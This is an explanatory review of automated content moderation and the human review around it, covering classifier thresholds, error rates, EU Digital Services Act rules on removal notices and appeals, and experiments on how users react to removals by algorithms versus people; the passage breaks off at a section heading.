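# Human oversight of automated content moderation: user reactions to removals and flags, and support for moderators who correct machine decisions

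## How automated moderation works and where people can correct it

Content moderation means finding posts, listings and accounts that break a platform's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about them. Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces all do it, and the large ones leave most of it to software because people could not keep up with the volume. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in one three-month period, according to legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

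The software misses some content that breaks the rules and removes some that doesn't. When it wrongly removes a post, a listing or a whole account, the user sometimes gets no explanation. Moderators, the paid or volunteer staff who decide whether an item breaks the rules, are supposed to notice the mistake and undo it.

### One post and one listing

Posts that break no rule can still closely resemble violations, as two invented cases show. In the first, a woman writes a post containing a slur for her own ethnic group, which she uses about herself with some pride. In the second, a man offers a second-hand child car seat on a marketplace that bans recalled seats as prohibited items. His seat's model number is one digit away from that of a recalled seat.

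Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs automated checks when someone posts, and eBay can block a listing while the seller is still creating it. A program called a classifier analyzes the text and pictures and scores how likely the item is to break a rule, say 0.83 for the post and 0.97 for the car seat. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes this prediction and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the item, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a review team.

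That second system acts on items that score above set thresholds. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which software may remove near-certain violations by itself and people review the less certain ones. Suppose the platforms in the example remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a moderator. The car seat is removed at once, without human review. The post goes into a queue. Meta sorts its queue by severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of violation. Another user can start the same process days later by flagging an item, which means marking it as something that may break a rule. A flag doesn't guarantee human review, since Meta's software resolves some user reports by itself.

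If the moderator decides against the post, the platform takes it down and sends the user a removal notice, which says what was removed and, in some designs, why and by whom. The platform may also impose a penalty, such as a loss of advertising income or account disablement, which closes the user's whole account temporarily or permanently. The user can then appeal, which means asking the platform to review the decision. A person might see the car seat listing for the first time during an appeal, and only if the seller files one.

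### Matching, trained classifiers and written policies

The oldest and cheapest technique matches uploads against known files without judging their meaning. A program computes a hash, a short string of digits, from each picture or video and compares it with a database of hashes from material the platform has already banned. Engineers design image hashes so that resizing or recompressing a picture changes only a few digits, and the program counts a small enough difference as a match. YouTube's Content ID, which Griffin and Stallman use as their example, searches this way for copies of reference files that copyright holders supply.

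Matching goes wrong on near-copies. Meta gives the example of a picture of a false health headline. A screenshot of that picture, with a computer's menu bar along the top, should also be removed. A third version looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. Matching loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true version, while stricter matching misses the screenshot. A wrong entry in the database is worse, because the system then removes every copy of an innocent picture, and restoring one copy doesn't correct the entry.

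Trained classifiers can handle material that no one has seen before. They learn from examples that people have labelled, so their scores reflect past decisions, including the bad ones. At Meta, a new classifier starts with low confidence and reviewers make the final decisions, thousands of which are then used to train it further. Some rules suit automation better than others. The social network Bluesky uses an outside service to automate six labels for sex, gore and self-harm, while human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026).

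Large language models can work directly from a platform's written policy. The platform puts the policy into the model's instructions, adds the post, and asks for a verdict. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with models that process both text and images, using 4,000 Bluesky posts that team members had labelled by hand. When the instructions held only a short description of each forbidden category, 242 words in all, the models flagged far more posts than the annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and their exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Editing the policy text can therefore change how much is flagged, a bit like adjusting a threshold. This gives people a convenient way to intervene, since editing a sentence is quicker than collecting new training examples.

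It doesn't make the rules unambiguous, though. Two models with the same full policy usually agreed, but they disagreed on crude posts, which one tended to label rude and the other safe. Two of the researchers independently judged these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Computing power is another limit. Gemma 4, one of the stronger freely available models, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, while the team collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or roughly 2,600 a minute. A platform would need to run dozens of copies in parallel, which is a decent reason to keep filters that need less computing in front of the model.

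In 2026 Meta moved more of its moderation to systems of this kind. Its plan, published in March, keeps people involved in appeals from users whose accounts have been disabled (Meta, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company wants them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

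### What the error figures mean

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts and 1,000 of them break a rule. The system catches 800 of those. It also flags 495 of the other 99,000, and each of these is a false positive, a permitted item that the system flagged or removed. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really broke the rule:

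800 / (800 + 495) ≈ 62%

The system judged 99.3% of all posts correctly and was wrong about only 0.5% of permitted posts, yet 38% of the people the platform contacts did nothing wrong. The 99.3% figure is accurate but leaves out most of what matters to a user whose post was removed.

Precision depends heavily on the share of posts that break the rule. Suppose the same system still catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of other posts, but 10,000 of the 100,000 posts break the rule. It catches 8,000 violations and wrongly flags 450 posts, so its precision rises to about 95%. Precision measured on a test set full of violations can therefore be far higher than the same system's precision on ordinary posts.

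Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows show a stricter and a looser setting. All the figures are invented.

| Score needed for a flag | Violations caught (of 1,000) | Permitted posts flagged (of 99,000) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 99 | 86% | 60% |
| As in the example | 800 | 495 | 62% | 80% |
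| Lower | 950 | 2,970 | 24% | 95% |

The best row depends on the use. A platform might accept the bottom one for material that could get someone killed, particularly if a person checks the flags before anything is removed, but it would be a terrible setting for automatically removing rude jokes.

Bluesky's automated moderation seems to be among the more cautious systems. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% to be violations. Bluesky's system had precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.12 on that sample, so it flagged nothing by mistake but caught only about one violation in eight. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 with the full written policy, had recall of 0.67 and precision of 0.55, so it found far more violations, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. The sample contained only 27 or so violations, so Bluesky's perfect precision is based on a handful of flagged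 posts. In a separate set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, drawn evenly from nine categories, the annotators considered about 16% acceptable. The annotators were the researchers, not professional moderators, and another team might have judged categories like rudeness differently.

### Where people can step in

Review before removal protects the user best, because the moderator can catch a mistake before it affects them. In the worked example, a careful moderator who read all 1,295 flagged posts would spare 495 people a wrongful removal. She could not catch the 200 violations that the system missed, because they never reach her queue.

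Review on appeal costs the platform much less because it covers only the cases that users contest. But it happens after the harm, and it depends on users to appeal. If users appeal one in ten of the 495 wrongful removals and the reviewer never errs, about 445 still stand.

People can also correct the system rather than individual decisions. An auditor samples decisions, including uncontested ones, and has experts judge them afresh. Staff then change whatever caused the errors, such as the threshold, the wording of a rule, the training examples or an entry in the hash database. Griffin and Stallman think this is the best use of scarce expert time. When they wrote, Facebook had 15,000 moderators working to quotas and rigid procedures. The two expect that a heavier caseload would produce more rubber-stamping and few better decisions. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid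 staff that reads representative samples and gives detailed feedback.

Fixing one bad database entry can protect thousands of posts, which supports Griffin and Stallman's argument. But they make a legal and policy argument rather than test it empirically, and an audit that improves future decisions does little for someone who has already lost an account. Griffin and Stallman acknowledge this limit for the most severe penalty. They say people who lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with that person, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts.

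### Why a human reader may change nothing

The moderator reviewing the slur post can correct the flag only if her working conditions allow it, and a process can be called "human review" whether those conditions are good or bad.

Lack of time and, less obviously, lack of information make it harder for reviewers to correct machine decisions. A quota that allows a few seconds per post makes reviewers more likely to accept the answer already on the screen. Meta's *How review teams work* acknowledges that the same slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, and Meta sometimes gives reviewers background on such words. But to know who wrote the post, a reviewer would also need the profile or the surrounding conversation. It would also help to know what set off the flag, since a stray word calls for a different check from a match with an old banned image.

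What a reviewer can correct also depends on her authority. If she can mark a post as permitted but cannot reopen the account that the platform disabled because of it, the user remains locked out. Meta's reviewers can pass cases up to subject specialists, which helps when they recognise that a case is hard.

Finally, her judgement has to be independent of the first one. A moderator who sees "hate speech, 0.83" before she reads the post is more likely to agree with it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An appeal that goes back to the same person or model has a similar weakness. Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who approves a wrong flag may also make the software more likely to repeat the mistake.

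### What EU law requires

The European Union has written some of this into law in the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, which governs online services. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. The DSA's rules on notices and appeals cover marketplace listings as well as social media posts. The details below follow the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2022).

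Article 17 deals with the removal notice, under the name "statement of reasons". Any company that stores content for users must send one when it removes, hides or demotes an item, stops payments, or suspends or closes an account, on the ground that the content is illegal or against its terms. The statement has to contain:

- the restriction itself and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers
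- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed someone's report or the company's own checks
- where applicable, the use of automated means in taking the decision, and whether such means detected the content
- the law or contract term that the company relied on, with an explanation of why the content falls under it
- the ways to contest the decision

The car-seat seller should therefore learn that software both found and removed his listing, and why the seat seemed to fall under the recall rule. Article 17 does not entitle him to the score, the threshold or the program's error rate. Companies must instead include indicators of accuracy and possible error in their public reports under Article 15. Article 17 also requires no statement if the company lacks the user's contact details, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if an authority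 ordered the removal.

Article 20 covers appeals and applies to online platforms, except those run by micro and small firms that the EU hasn't designated as very large. For at least six months after notifying the user of its decision, the platform must accept complaints electronically and free of charge. People who reported an item that the platform left up can also complain. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, and it must give every complainant a reasoned answer. A vague notice makes it harder to appeal, because a seller who doesn't know which rule he supposedly broke can hardly supply those grounds.

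Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by software alone. The first decision can therefore be fully automatic, with human involvement required only once someone complains.

It is debatable how much human involvement the clause requires. Griffin and Stallman read it as allowing staff to supervise the complaint system without opening each complaint, and they cite a passage in the law's preamble that subjects the "systems" to human review. The word "supervision" supports their reading. But the clause also refers back to the reasoned decisions that individual complainants receive and bars platforms from basing those decisions on automated means alone, which could mean that staff must be involved in each one. Under this second reading, a platform would be taking a legal risk if software settled every complaint and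 staff only audited samples. Under either reading, Article 20 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision.

A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee, and should normally get a decision within 90 days. The decision does not bind the platform, so a seller would have to go to court to force it to relist the car seat.

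## Experiments on how users judge removals by machines and by people

Under EU law, a removal notice must disclose any part that software played in the decision. A fairly simple experiment can test whether that disclosure changes how people judge a removal. Researchers show all participants the same post and the same decision, tell some that a person made it and others that a program did, and compare their ratings. Participants are assigned to the two groups at random, so a difference too large to be luck must come from what they were told about who made the decision.

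In several experiments people trust the machine as much as a human moderator, in one they find it more transparent, and in others they trust or accept it less. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from which people the machine was compared with, and some of it may come from the reason given for the removal. These differences don't fully explain the results of a recent Austrian experiment.

### The same removal under two names

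*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,870 people in April 2020, with 902 in the United States, 975 in the Netherlands and 993 in Portugal. The samples were representative of each country's internet users. Each participant saw a profane or hateful post, then a notice that the platform had removed it. The hateful post attacked Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese one and foreigners in the Dutch one. Some participants read that a human moderator called John, Joost or Pedro had removed the post, and others that an algorithm called ModerHate had. The notice said only that the post broke the platform's rules, added a working link to the community guidelines, or named the specific reason, profanity or hate speech.

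Participants then rated the removal on seven-point scales for the fairness of the outcome, the fairness of the procedure, transparency, trust in the moderator, and legitimacy, meaning the moderator's right to decide. Before collecting any data, the researchers published their prediction that the algorithm would score lower than the human moderator on trust, legitimacy and transparency. Trust and legitimacy scores were about the same for both. The algorithm scored higher on transparency, but only when the notice gave no reason, averaging 4.90 against the human moderator's 4.66. When the notice gave a link or a specific reason, their transparency scores were within a tenth of a point of each other.

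This result is surprising because most writing on the subject assumes that algorithms are less transparent than people. Perhaps users hear "an algorithm removed this" as an explanation, while "John removed this" leaves them with questions about John. The gap is only a quarter of a point, so it doesn't need an elaborate explanation.

ModerHate also had an easy job. Every participant saw a post that really was offensive and a removal that was arguably correct. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that people tend to punish algorithms more heavily than humans for mistakes, so a version with wrongful removals might have gone worse for the machine. (Facebook paid for the study with an unrestricted gift. The researchers say the company had no part in designing, running or reporting it.)

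Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, also found equal trust in AI and human moderators, using quite a different set-up. According to accounts from Penn State and the moderation company Unitary, they told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a moderation system still in development, gave them definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, and showed each of them one of four posts. The researchers varied who had classified the post (AI, a human, or both), whether the verdict was "flagged" or "not flagged", and how much of the system participants could see. Some saw nothing of its workings, some saw a list of words that pointed to a violation, and some could suggest words of their own. This made 18 combinations with about 38 people in each, which is few for detecting small effects.

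Although average trust was equal, participants who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted the AI more, and those who thought machines couldn't grasp nuance trusted it less. Conservatives were more likely than others to trust it, which the researchers thought might reflect distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. In a companion paper, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2022), Molina and Sundar linked people's views of machines to individual differences in trust. Because they measured these views rather than assigning them, it is unclear whether a platform that advertised the accuracy of its software would win over sceptics or annoy them.

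Participants who added their own words to the list trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human editor, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*. Molina and Sundar attribute the gain in trust to a greater sense of agency, which is plausible but slightly worrying. In her dissertation *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro found that control settings on social media made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A suggestion box might likewise raise trust in a classifier even if nobody reads the suggestions.

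### Decisions that people and machines make together

Experimental support for joint moderation by machines and people is weaker than its popularity as a compromise suggests. Platforms often describe their own systems as joint moderation.

Wang and Kim (2023) ran an online experiment on hate speech removal with 478 people. The moderator was an AI, a human or both together, and the removal came with or without an explanation. On average, the type of moderator made no difference to how trustworthy the decision seemed or how willing people were to accept it. When participants got an explanation, they found joint decisions more trustworthy than decisions by humans alone, and this made them more willing to accept the removal.

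The advantage was statistically significant when the hate speech targeted Muslims, but not when it targeted gay people. Wang and Kim's result therefore depends on the combination of a joint decision, an explanation and a particular target group. Researchers who test several combinations will sometimes find an effect by chance, and it isn't obvious why adding a machine should help with hatred of Muslims but not with hatred of gay people. The study also compared joint decisions with decisions by humans alone, so it gives a platform that already relies on software no particular reason to expect that adding people would increase trust.

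Molina and Sundar's experiment also included joint decisions by AI and humans, and Unitary's *Human vs. Machine* reports that participants trusted the system more in that case. Unitary sells automated moderation and, on the same page, offers a guide to combining it with human review, so its summary deserves some caution. In their own abstract, Molina and Sundar single out user feedback as what raised trust.

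### Which humans the machine is up against

When an experiment finds that people trust machines less than humans, the humans may be paid strangers, a panel of experts, or other users of the site. The experiments differ on this more than is apparent from their titles.

*Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) compared flags attributed to an automated system with flags attributed to other users. The experiment was the most lifelike of the group because it ran for two days on a realistic simulation of a social network. According to Unitary, 397 Americans set up accounts, wrote posts and logged in at least twice a day. Each day their feed contained a comment flagged as harassment, with a label attributing the flag to "our automated system", to other users, or to nobody in particular.

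Participants trusted the decision less, and saw less accountability in the system, when AI flagged the comment than when other users did. The difference was larger for ambiguously worded comments than for plainly abusive ones. Ratings of fairness and objectivity did not differ, nor did participants' confidence that they understood the process. Unitary reports that the AI also did no worse than an unnamed source. Ozanne and colleagues' participants may therefore have placed extra trust in other users rather than less trust in the AI. These results suggest that a platform would not gain trust by leaving out the word "automated".

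In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared moderation decisions by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels, and "digital juries" drawn from a platform's users. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, one from each kind of decision-maker. The decisions concerned real posts involving incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. The team used a preliminary survey to choose nine posts that split opinion from an initial set of 58. They randomly assigned whether participants saw a post taken down or left up.

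After each decision, participants answered five questions about satisfaction, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using the process, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Together the answers give a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.8 points below contractors. That difference could easily be chance, but with 93 participants the study was too small to rule out a modest preference for contractors.

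When asked to compare the four directly, 51% of participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial, while only 9% picked the contractor. Yet 34% called the algorithm the least trustworthy, about the same share as chose the contractor. People seem able to believe that a machine is impartial and still expect it to make mistakes. Their complaints fit this interpretation, as they worried that contractors would follow their own biases or the company's, but criticised algorithms for poor performance and for missing context.

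Pan and colleagues also read the answers as a sign that people want human oversight of algorithms. But only 28 people trusted the algorithm most. About three of them (11%) made their support depend on checks and balances, and about two (7%) on being able to appeal to a human.

The newest experiment is less favourable to machines. Wiesner (2026), in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, asked a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users to judge randomly assigned moderation scenarios. Each scenario involved either insults or misinformation, a human or an AI moderator, and an explanation or none. The moderator could delete the comment, attach a warning label, remind the writer of the guidelines, or post a public reply objecting to the comment (counterspeech). Participants mostly favoured deletion for insults and preferred more interactive methods for misinformation. They accepted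 moderation by humans more than moderation by AI.

The table sorts the comparisons by the human alternative.

| Human alternative | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named employee of the platform | Gonçalves and colleagues | Equal trust; the algorithm seemed more transparent when the notice gave no reason |
| Human moderator or editor | Molina and Sundar | Equal trust on average |
| Human moderator | Wang and Kim | Equal trust and acceptance |
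| Human moderator | Wiesner | Higher acceptance for the human |
| Paid contractor | Pan and colleagues | No clear difference in legitimacy |
| Jury of users | Pan and colleagues | No clear difference in legitimacy |
| Other users who flag a comment | Ozanne and colleagues | Higher trust for the users, especially on ambiguous comments |
| Panel of experts | Pan and colleagues | Higher legitimacy for the panel |

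Ordinary moderators do about as well as machines in most of these rows, while experts and fellow users have a clearer advantage over machines. Wiesner's study is the exception, with people accepting human moderators more than AI. One possible reason is that her moderators did more than delete comments. People may not mind software that removes an insult but dislike software that argues with them about vaccines, and a preference averaged over all four responses would mix these reactions. The comments in her study were also legal speech, and reasonable people disagree about whether anyone should intervene in such cases. Or Austrians in a recent survey may think less of AI than Americans did in 2022. Barr, summarising the study for the University of Vienna, writes that people "trusted" human moderators more, but Wiesner measured acceptance, which can differ from trust.

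### Hate speech, profanity and unclear cases

Gonçalves and colleagues found no sign that people want humans to moderate hate speech, which takes judgement, but don't mind machines moderating profanity, which a word list can catch. They had predicted this difference. Participants considered the removal of hate speech much fairer than the removal of profanity, by 1.24 points for outcome fairness in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal, and they made the same distinction whichever moderator had removed the post.

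Ambiguity is a more likely explanation than topic. Ozanne and colleagues varied it within the single category of harassment, and the AI compared least favorably on the unclear comments. Ambiguity could also explain Gonçalves and colleagues' null result, because their posts were fairly clear-cut. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that people disagreed about, so we would expect the algorithm to be rated lower. It did score slightly below the contractors, but the difference was well within chance and hardly counts as confirmation.

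If the ambiguity result holds up, it matters particularly for wrongful removals, because wrongly removed posts are often unclear, such as one in which a woman uses a slur about herself. Saying "our automated system decided" would reduce trust the most in such cases.

### A link to the guidelines and a specific reason

Many platforms explain a removal by linking to their rules. In the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, participants who got such a link rated the outcome as less fair and trusted the moderator less than participants who got no explanation and read only that the post had broken the rules. The researchers had expected the link to work somewhat better than no explanation and somewhat worse than a specific one.

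The table shows how each kind of notice changed the ratings, compared with no explanation from the same moderator. The entries are in points on the seven-point scales and combine the coefficients that Gonçalves and colleagues published for the profane post.

| Rating | Algorithm, link | Algorithm, specific reason | Human, link | Human, specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | −0.28 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.17 |
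| Fairness of the procedure | −0.17 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the moderator | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.16 |
| Transparency | +0.04 | +0.41 | +0.32 | +0.74 |

For the algorithm, only three of these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero: the drops in outcome fairness and trust after a link to the guidelines, and the rise in transparency after a specific reason. When a human moderator gave the link, outcome fairness hardly changed. Trust also fell more for the algorithm than for the human moderator, but that difference could be due to chance.

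None of these effects is large. The drop in trust is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. The researchers had not predicted what the link would do, only asked, and they estimated dozens of effects in the same model, so a replication would be useful. But even a platform that doubts the harm can use the finding that the link brought no detectable benefit on any measure when the moderator was an algorithm.

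Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect algorithms to tailor responses to them, so a link to a generic rules page disappoints them more than no explanation. A simpler explanation is that the link seems dismissive because it leaves people to work out which rule they broke. But the same link from a human moderator is just as dismissive, and it didn't lower ratings of outcome fairness. That gives the first explanation some support, although the experiment didn't measure what people expected.

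The link might also explain part of what Ozanne and colleagues found. Their participants saw a link to the harassment policy alongside each flagged comment, and Gonçalves and colleagues' participants rated the algorithm's decision as less fair than the human's in the condition that included a link. The two results only partly match, because Ozanne and colleagues found a difference in trust but not in fairness.

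Specific reasons did better than links, but the advantage was limited. They made both kinds of moderator seem more transparent, but they did not make an algorithm's removal seem fairer or raise trust in the algorithm. For the human moderator, ratings rose on every measure, and specific reasons raised trust in him significantly more than they raised trust in the algorithm. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they thought explanations would help an opaque system more.

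But the "specific reason" in this experiment was only the name of a category. Participants had just read an openly hateful post, so learning that the platform had removed it for hate speech told them very little. The EU's statement of reasons has to include more than a category. "Model number matches recall notice" would be useful to the car-seat seller because he could check the number and respond. Gonçalves and colleagues didn't test an explanation of that kind, so their weak result for reasons isn't evidence against giving more informative ones.

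### Agreement with the decision

People judge a moderator largely by whether they agree with the decision. Pan and colleagues asked participants whether each post should stay up, and compared the answer with what the platform had supposedly done. Legitimacy scores were about 7.4 points out of 20 higher when participants completely agreed with the decision than when they completely disagreed. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms. One step of agreement on a five-point scale therefore made about as much difference as replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts.

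This is strong evidence for a small study because the decision was random, so someone who wanted a post removed had the same chance as anyone else of seeing it removed. One of the five questions in the score asks about satisfaction with the decision, which would inflate the effect of agreement, but separate analyses of each question gave consistent results. Gonçalves and colleagues found something similar in passing. People who agreed with the offensive post, or had more negative attitudes to immigrants, thought the removal less fair, while the moderator's identity made almost no difference to that rating.

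Whether people agree with a decision about a post affects their ratings much more than who made the decision, so a study with a hundred participants can easily miss differences between moderators. Agreement doesn't explain why participants favour human moderators in some experiments but not in others, because in Pan and colleagues' data it raised ratings of all four decision-makers by about the same amount.

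Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared the judgements of 863 registered users with those of an AI system and professional moderators on the same real comments from an American publisher's site. The comments included violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and the exposure of private information. Users would have published roughly two-thirds of the comments. Their choices were closer to the AI's than to the professionals', and the disagreements were concentrated in particular categories, especially hate speech.

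Together with Pan and colleagues' result, this suggests that a platform could lose legitimacy by handing decisions to strict professionals, even if users say they prefer humans. But this inference is uncertain, because Barnoy's AI and the professionals made different decisions. The AI chose whether to publish a comment or hold it, and could be lenient because moderation would follow in either case. The professionals made the final choice to publish or block. Agreement with the average user is also a poor standard for hate speech, because the people it targets may be a small minority of those voting.

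### Whether the offer of an appeal helps

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an unfavourable automated decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs led people to see the decision-making as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

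The researchers' surprise was understandable, because users call for human review of automated decisions, as Vaccaro notes in her dissertation, and the EU's Digital Services Act has a whole article on complaints. The appeals that participants wrote may help explain the result. Many contested the particular decision, but people also objected to the inconsistency of the system as a whole, to the idea of automating moderation, and to the goal of moderating content at all, a complaint that no appeal form can settle.

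In later workshops, Vaccaro asked people to imagine a system they could really influence. Participants wanted much more than a text box and a submit button, including someone to represent them, help making their case, access to the people in charge, and compassion.

The finding concerns perceptions and shouldn't count against the right to appeal. An appeal that gets a post restored or an account reopened is worth having even if filling in the form doesn't make users feel better. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that most of the improvement in how users feel would come from winning the appeal.

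### Judging a removal that costs nothing

Nearly all participants in the experiments that compare moderators were bystanders. They read about the removal of a stranger's post and answered questions for a small payment (Pan and colleagues paid $1.82 for 15 minutes). No participant lost a photo archive, a customer base or an evening's work. Even Ozanne and colleagues' participants, who spent two days on a simulated network, judged flags on other people's comments.

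There are decent reasons to study bystanders rather than people whose own posts are removed. Most users never deal with a moderation team, but their general support still matters to a platform. Controlled experiments on people who post hate speech are also difficult because, as Gonçalves and colleagues point out, researchers would have to prompt participants to write it. But the same researchers warn that the effects might be stronger, or even reversed, for someone whose own post is removed. Bystanders tend to favor restricting objectionable material more than the people who publish it do.

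The experiments are an even weaker guide to reactions to wrongful removals. Participants in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment rated the removals 5.45 out of 7 on average for outcome fairness, as one would expect for a slur against immigrants. The car-seat seller would presumably start near 1. Ratings of deserved removals can't show whether he would care that an algorithm made the mistake, or whether a specific reason would soothe him. Pan and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it assigned decisions on disputed posts at random, so many participants saw an outcome they thought was wrong, but they had only an opinion at stake. Ratings also don't show whether anyone would post less, appeal or leave, which takes data on real removals. And the experiments used posts and comments, so applying them to marketplace listings is guesswork.

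The automated moderation in the older studies is also out of date. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data in April 2020, and Molina and Sundar's participants saw a classifier explained by a list of words. The large language models that platforms now use can write a paragraph about a particular post, mentioning the quotation marks, the joke or the reclaimed slur. This could make specific explanations much easier to produce. The models could also give fluent reasons for wrong decisions, and the older experiments don't show how users would react to those.

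The term "AI" also covers different systems. Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups through seven AI moderation systems and found them inconsistent in detecting hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. A participant who reads "an AI removed this post" has to imagine what kind of system did it, and people in 2020 and 2026 have probably imagined different ones. Gonçalves and colleagues expected attitudes to shift as the technology and its portrayal changed. Wiesner's less favourable result could be an early sign of that shift or a product of her scenarios. Repeating one of the older experiments unchanged, in the same countries, would help to determine which explanation is right.

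## What users do after a removal

Platform records show whether people post again after a removal, break the rules again or leave. Much of the research uses Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators there often explain a removal in a public comment, so researchers can collect the explanation and track what the user does next. But moderators don't remove posts at random, so it is hard to tell what the same users would have done without a removal.

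### Bots, teams and named moderators on Reddit

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed 9,285,410 Reddit users through 11,795,036 moderation events in 61,261 subreddits between January 2021 and December 2025. Each event is a comment in which a moderator explains a removal and names the user. The data don't include silent removals, so the researchers can compare kinds of explanation but can't tell whether explaining works better than saying nothing.

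They inferred the type of moderator from the username, counting names containing "bot" or "auto" as bots, names containing "modteam" as team accounts, and all others as people. This method is crude, since it would count a human moderator called BotanyFan as a bot, but it is probably right most of the time. Bots sent 86% of the explanations.

Each user gets a score from 0 to 1 for three outcomes. Self-censorship means a steep drop in posting, which the researchers measure with

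ln(posts after the removal / (posts before it + 1))

where the added 1 stands for the removed post. The score reaches 0.5 when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level, a drop that only one Reddit user in 20 exceeds in an ordinary month. Under the published formula, someone who goes from ten posts to one scores 0.69, someone who goes from ten to five scores 0.18, and someone who doesn't change at all still scores 0.07. Resistance means that moderators keep having to act against the user, and its score climbs steeply once they act on about half of the later posts. Compliance is what remains:

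compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

A user therefore counts as compliant if they keep posting at something like the old rate and moderators seldom act against them again.

Users self-censored less and complied more after an explanation from a bot than after one from a personal or team account. Compared with bots, self-censorship scores averaged 0.072 higher for personal accounts and 0.085 higher for team accounts. Both differences are smaller than the gap of about 0.10 between a user who carries on as before and one who halves their posting. Compliance was 0.045 lower for personal accounts than for bots, and 0.078 lower for team accounts. Resistance barely differed, because most users in every group never had another removal.

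Compliance also varied with the type of violation. It averaged 0.878 after formatting mistakes, such as a badly written title, and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content. Bots had an advantage in every category, and it was larger for more serious violations.

Zhou and colleagues think users take a bot's message as the application of a rule and a person's message as a judgement on them. They suspect that team accounts do worst because users can't tell whom they are dealing with and see no point in appealing. This is plausible and fits the experiment in which Facebook users called algorithms the most impartial decision-makers. But the bots also had much easier cases. About 55% of their explanations concerned account issues, compared with 18% for team accounts and 15% for personal accounts. These issues include too little karma, the points a user earns from other people's votes, and an account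 that is too new, which the user can resolve by waiting a week. Harmful or illegal content made up 0.5% of the bots' explanations, compared with 7% for team accounts and 4% for personal ones.

The mix of categories doesn't fully explain the gap, since the gap also appears within each category. But bots tend to handle cases that a simple rule can catch, while people handle those that someone has to read, and the categories are too broad to control for that difference. The self-censorship formula may also understate the decline in posting after bot removals. For a newcomer with no earlier posts, a single later post counts as no decline, and newcomers are the people that rules about account age and karma stop. The formula is undefined for someone who never posts again, because zero has no logarithm, so the scores of people who left depend on some further adjustment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge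 that their design can't establish cause and effect.

### How moderators word the explanation

The same researchers measured the style of each explanation with software that counts types of words, then compared it with users' later behaviour. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, more than four times as strongly for low-quality posts and for harmful content as for account issues. Users tended to resist less when messages had a warm tone or used language about causes and reasons. Messages that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with less withdrawal but more resistance.

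Reasoned explanations seemed to help most when the user could fix the problem. Messages with many of the connecting words used to lay out an argument were associated with less resistance after formatting mistakes and more resistance after account issues. This makes sense, because a user can't change the age of an account.

This evidence does not justify shortening every removal notice. A moderator may write at length because the user has already caused trouble or is likely to object, so the conflict may be the reason for the long message rather than the result of it. The team also tested 480 combinations of wording and context, and only 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

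### Whether an explanation prevents the next removal

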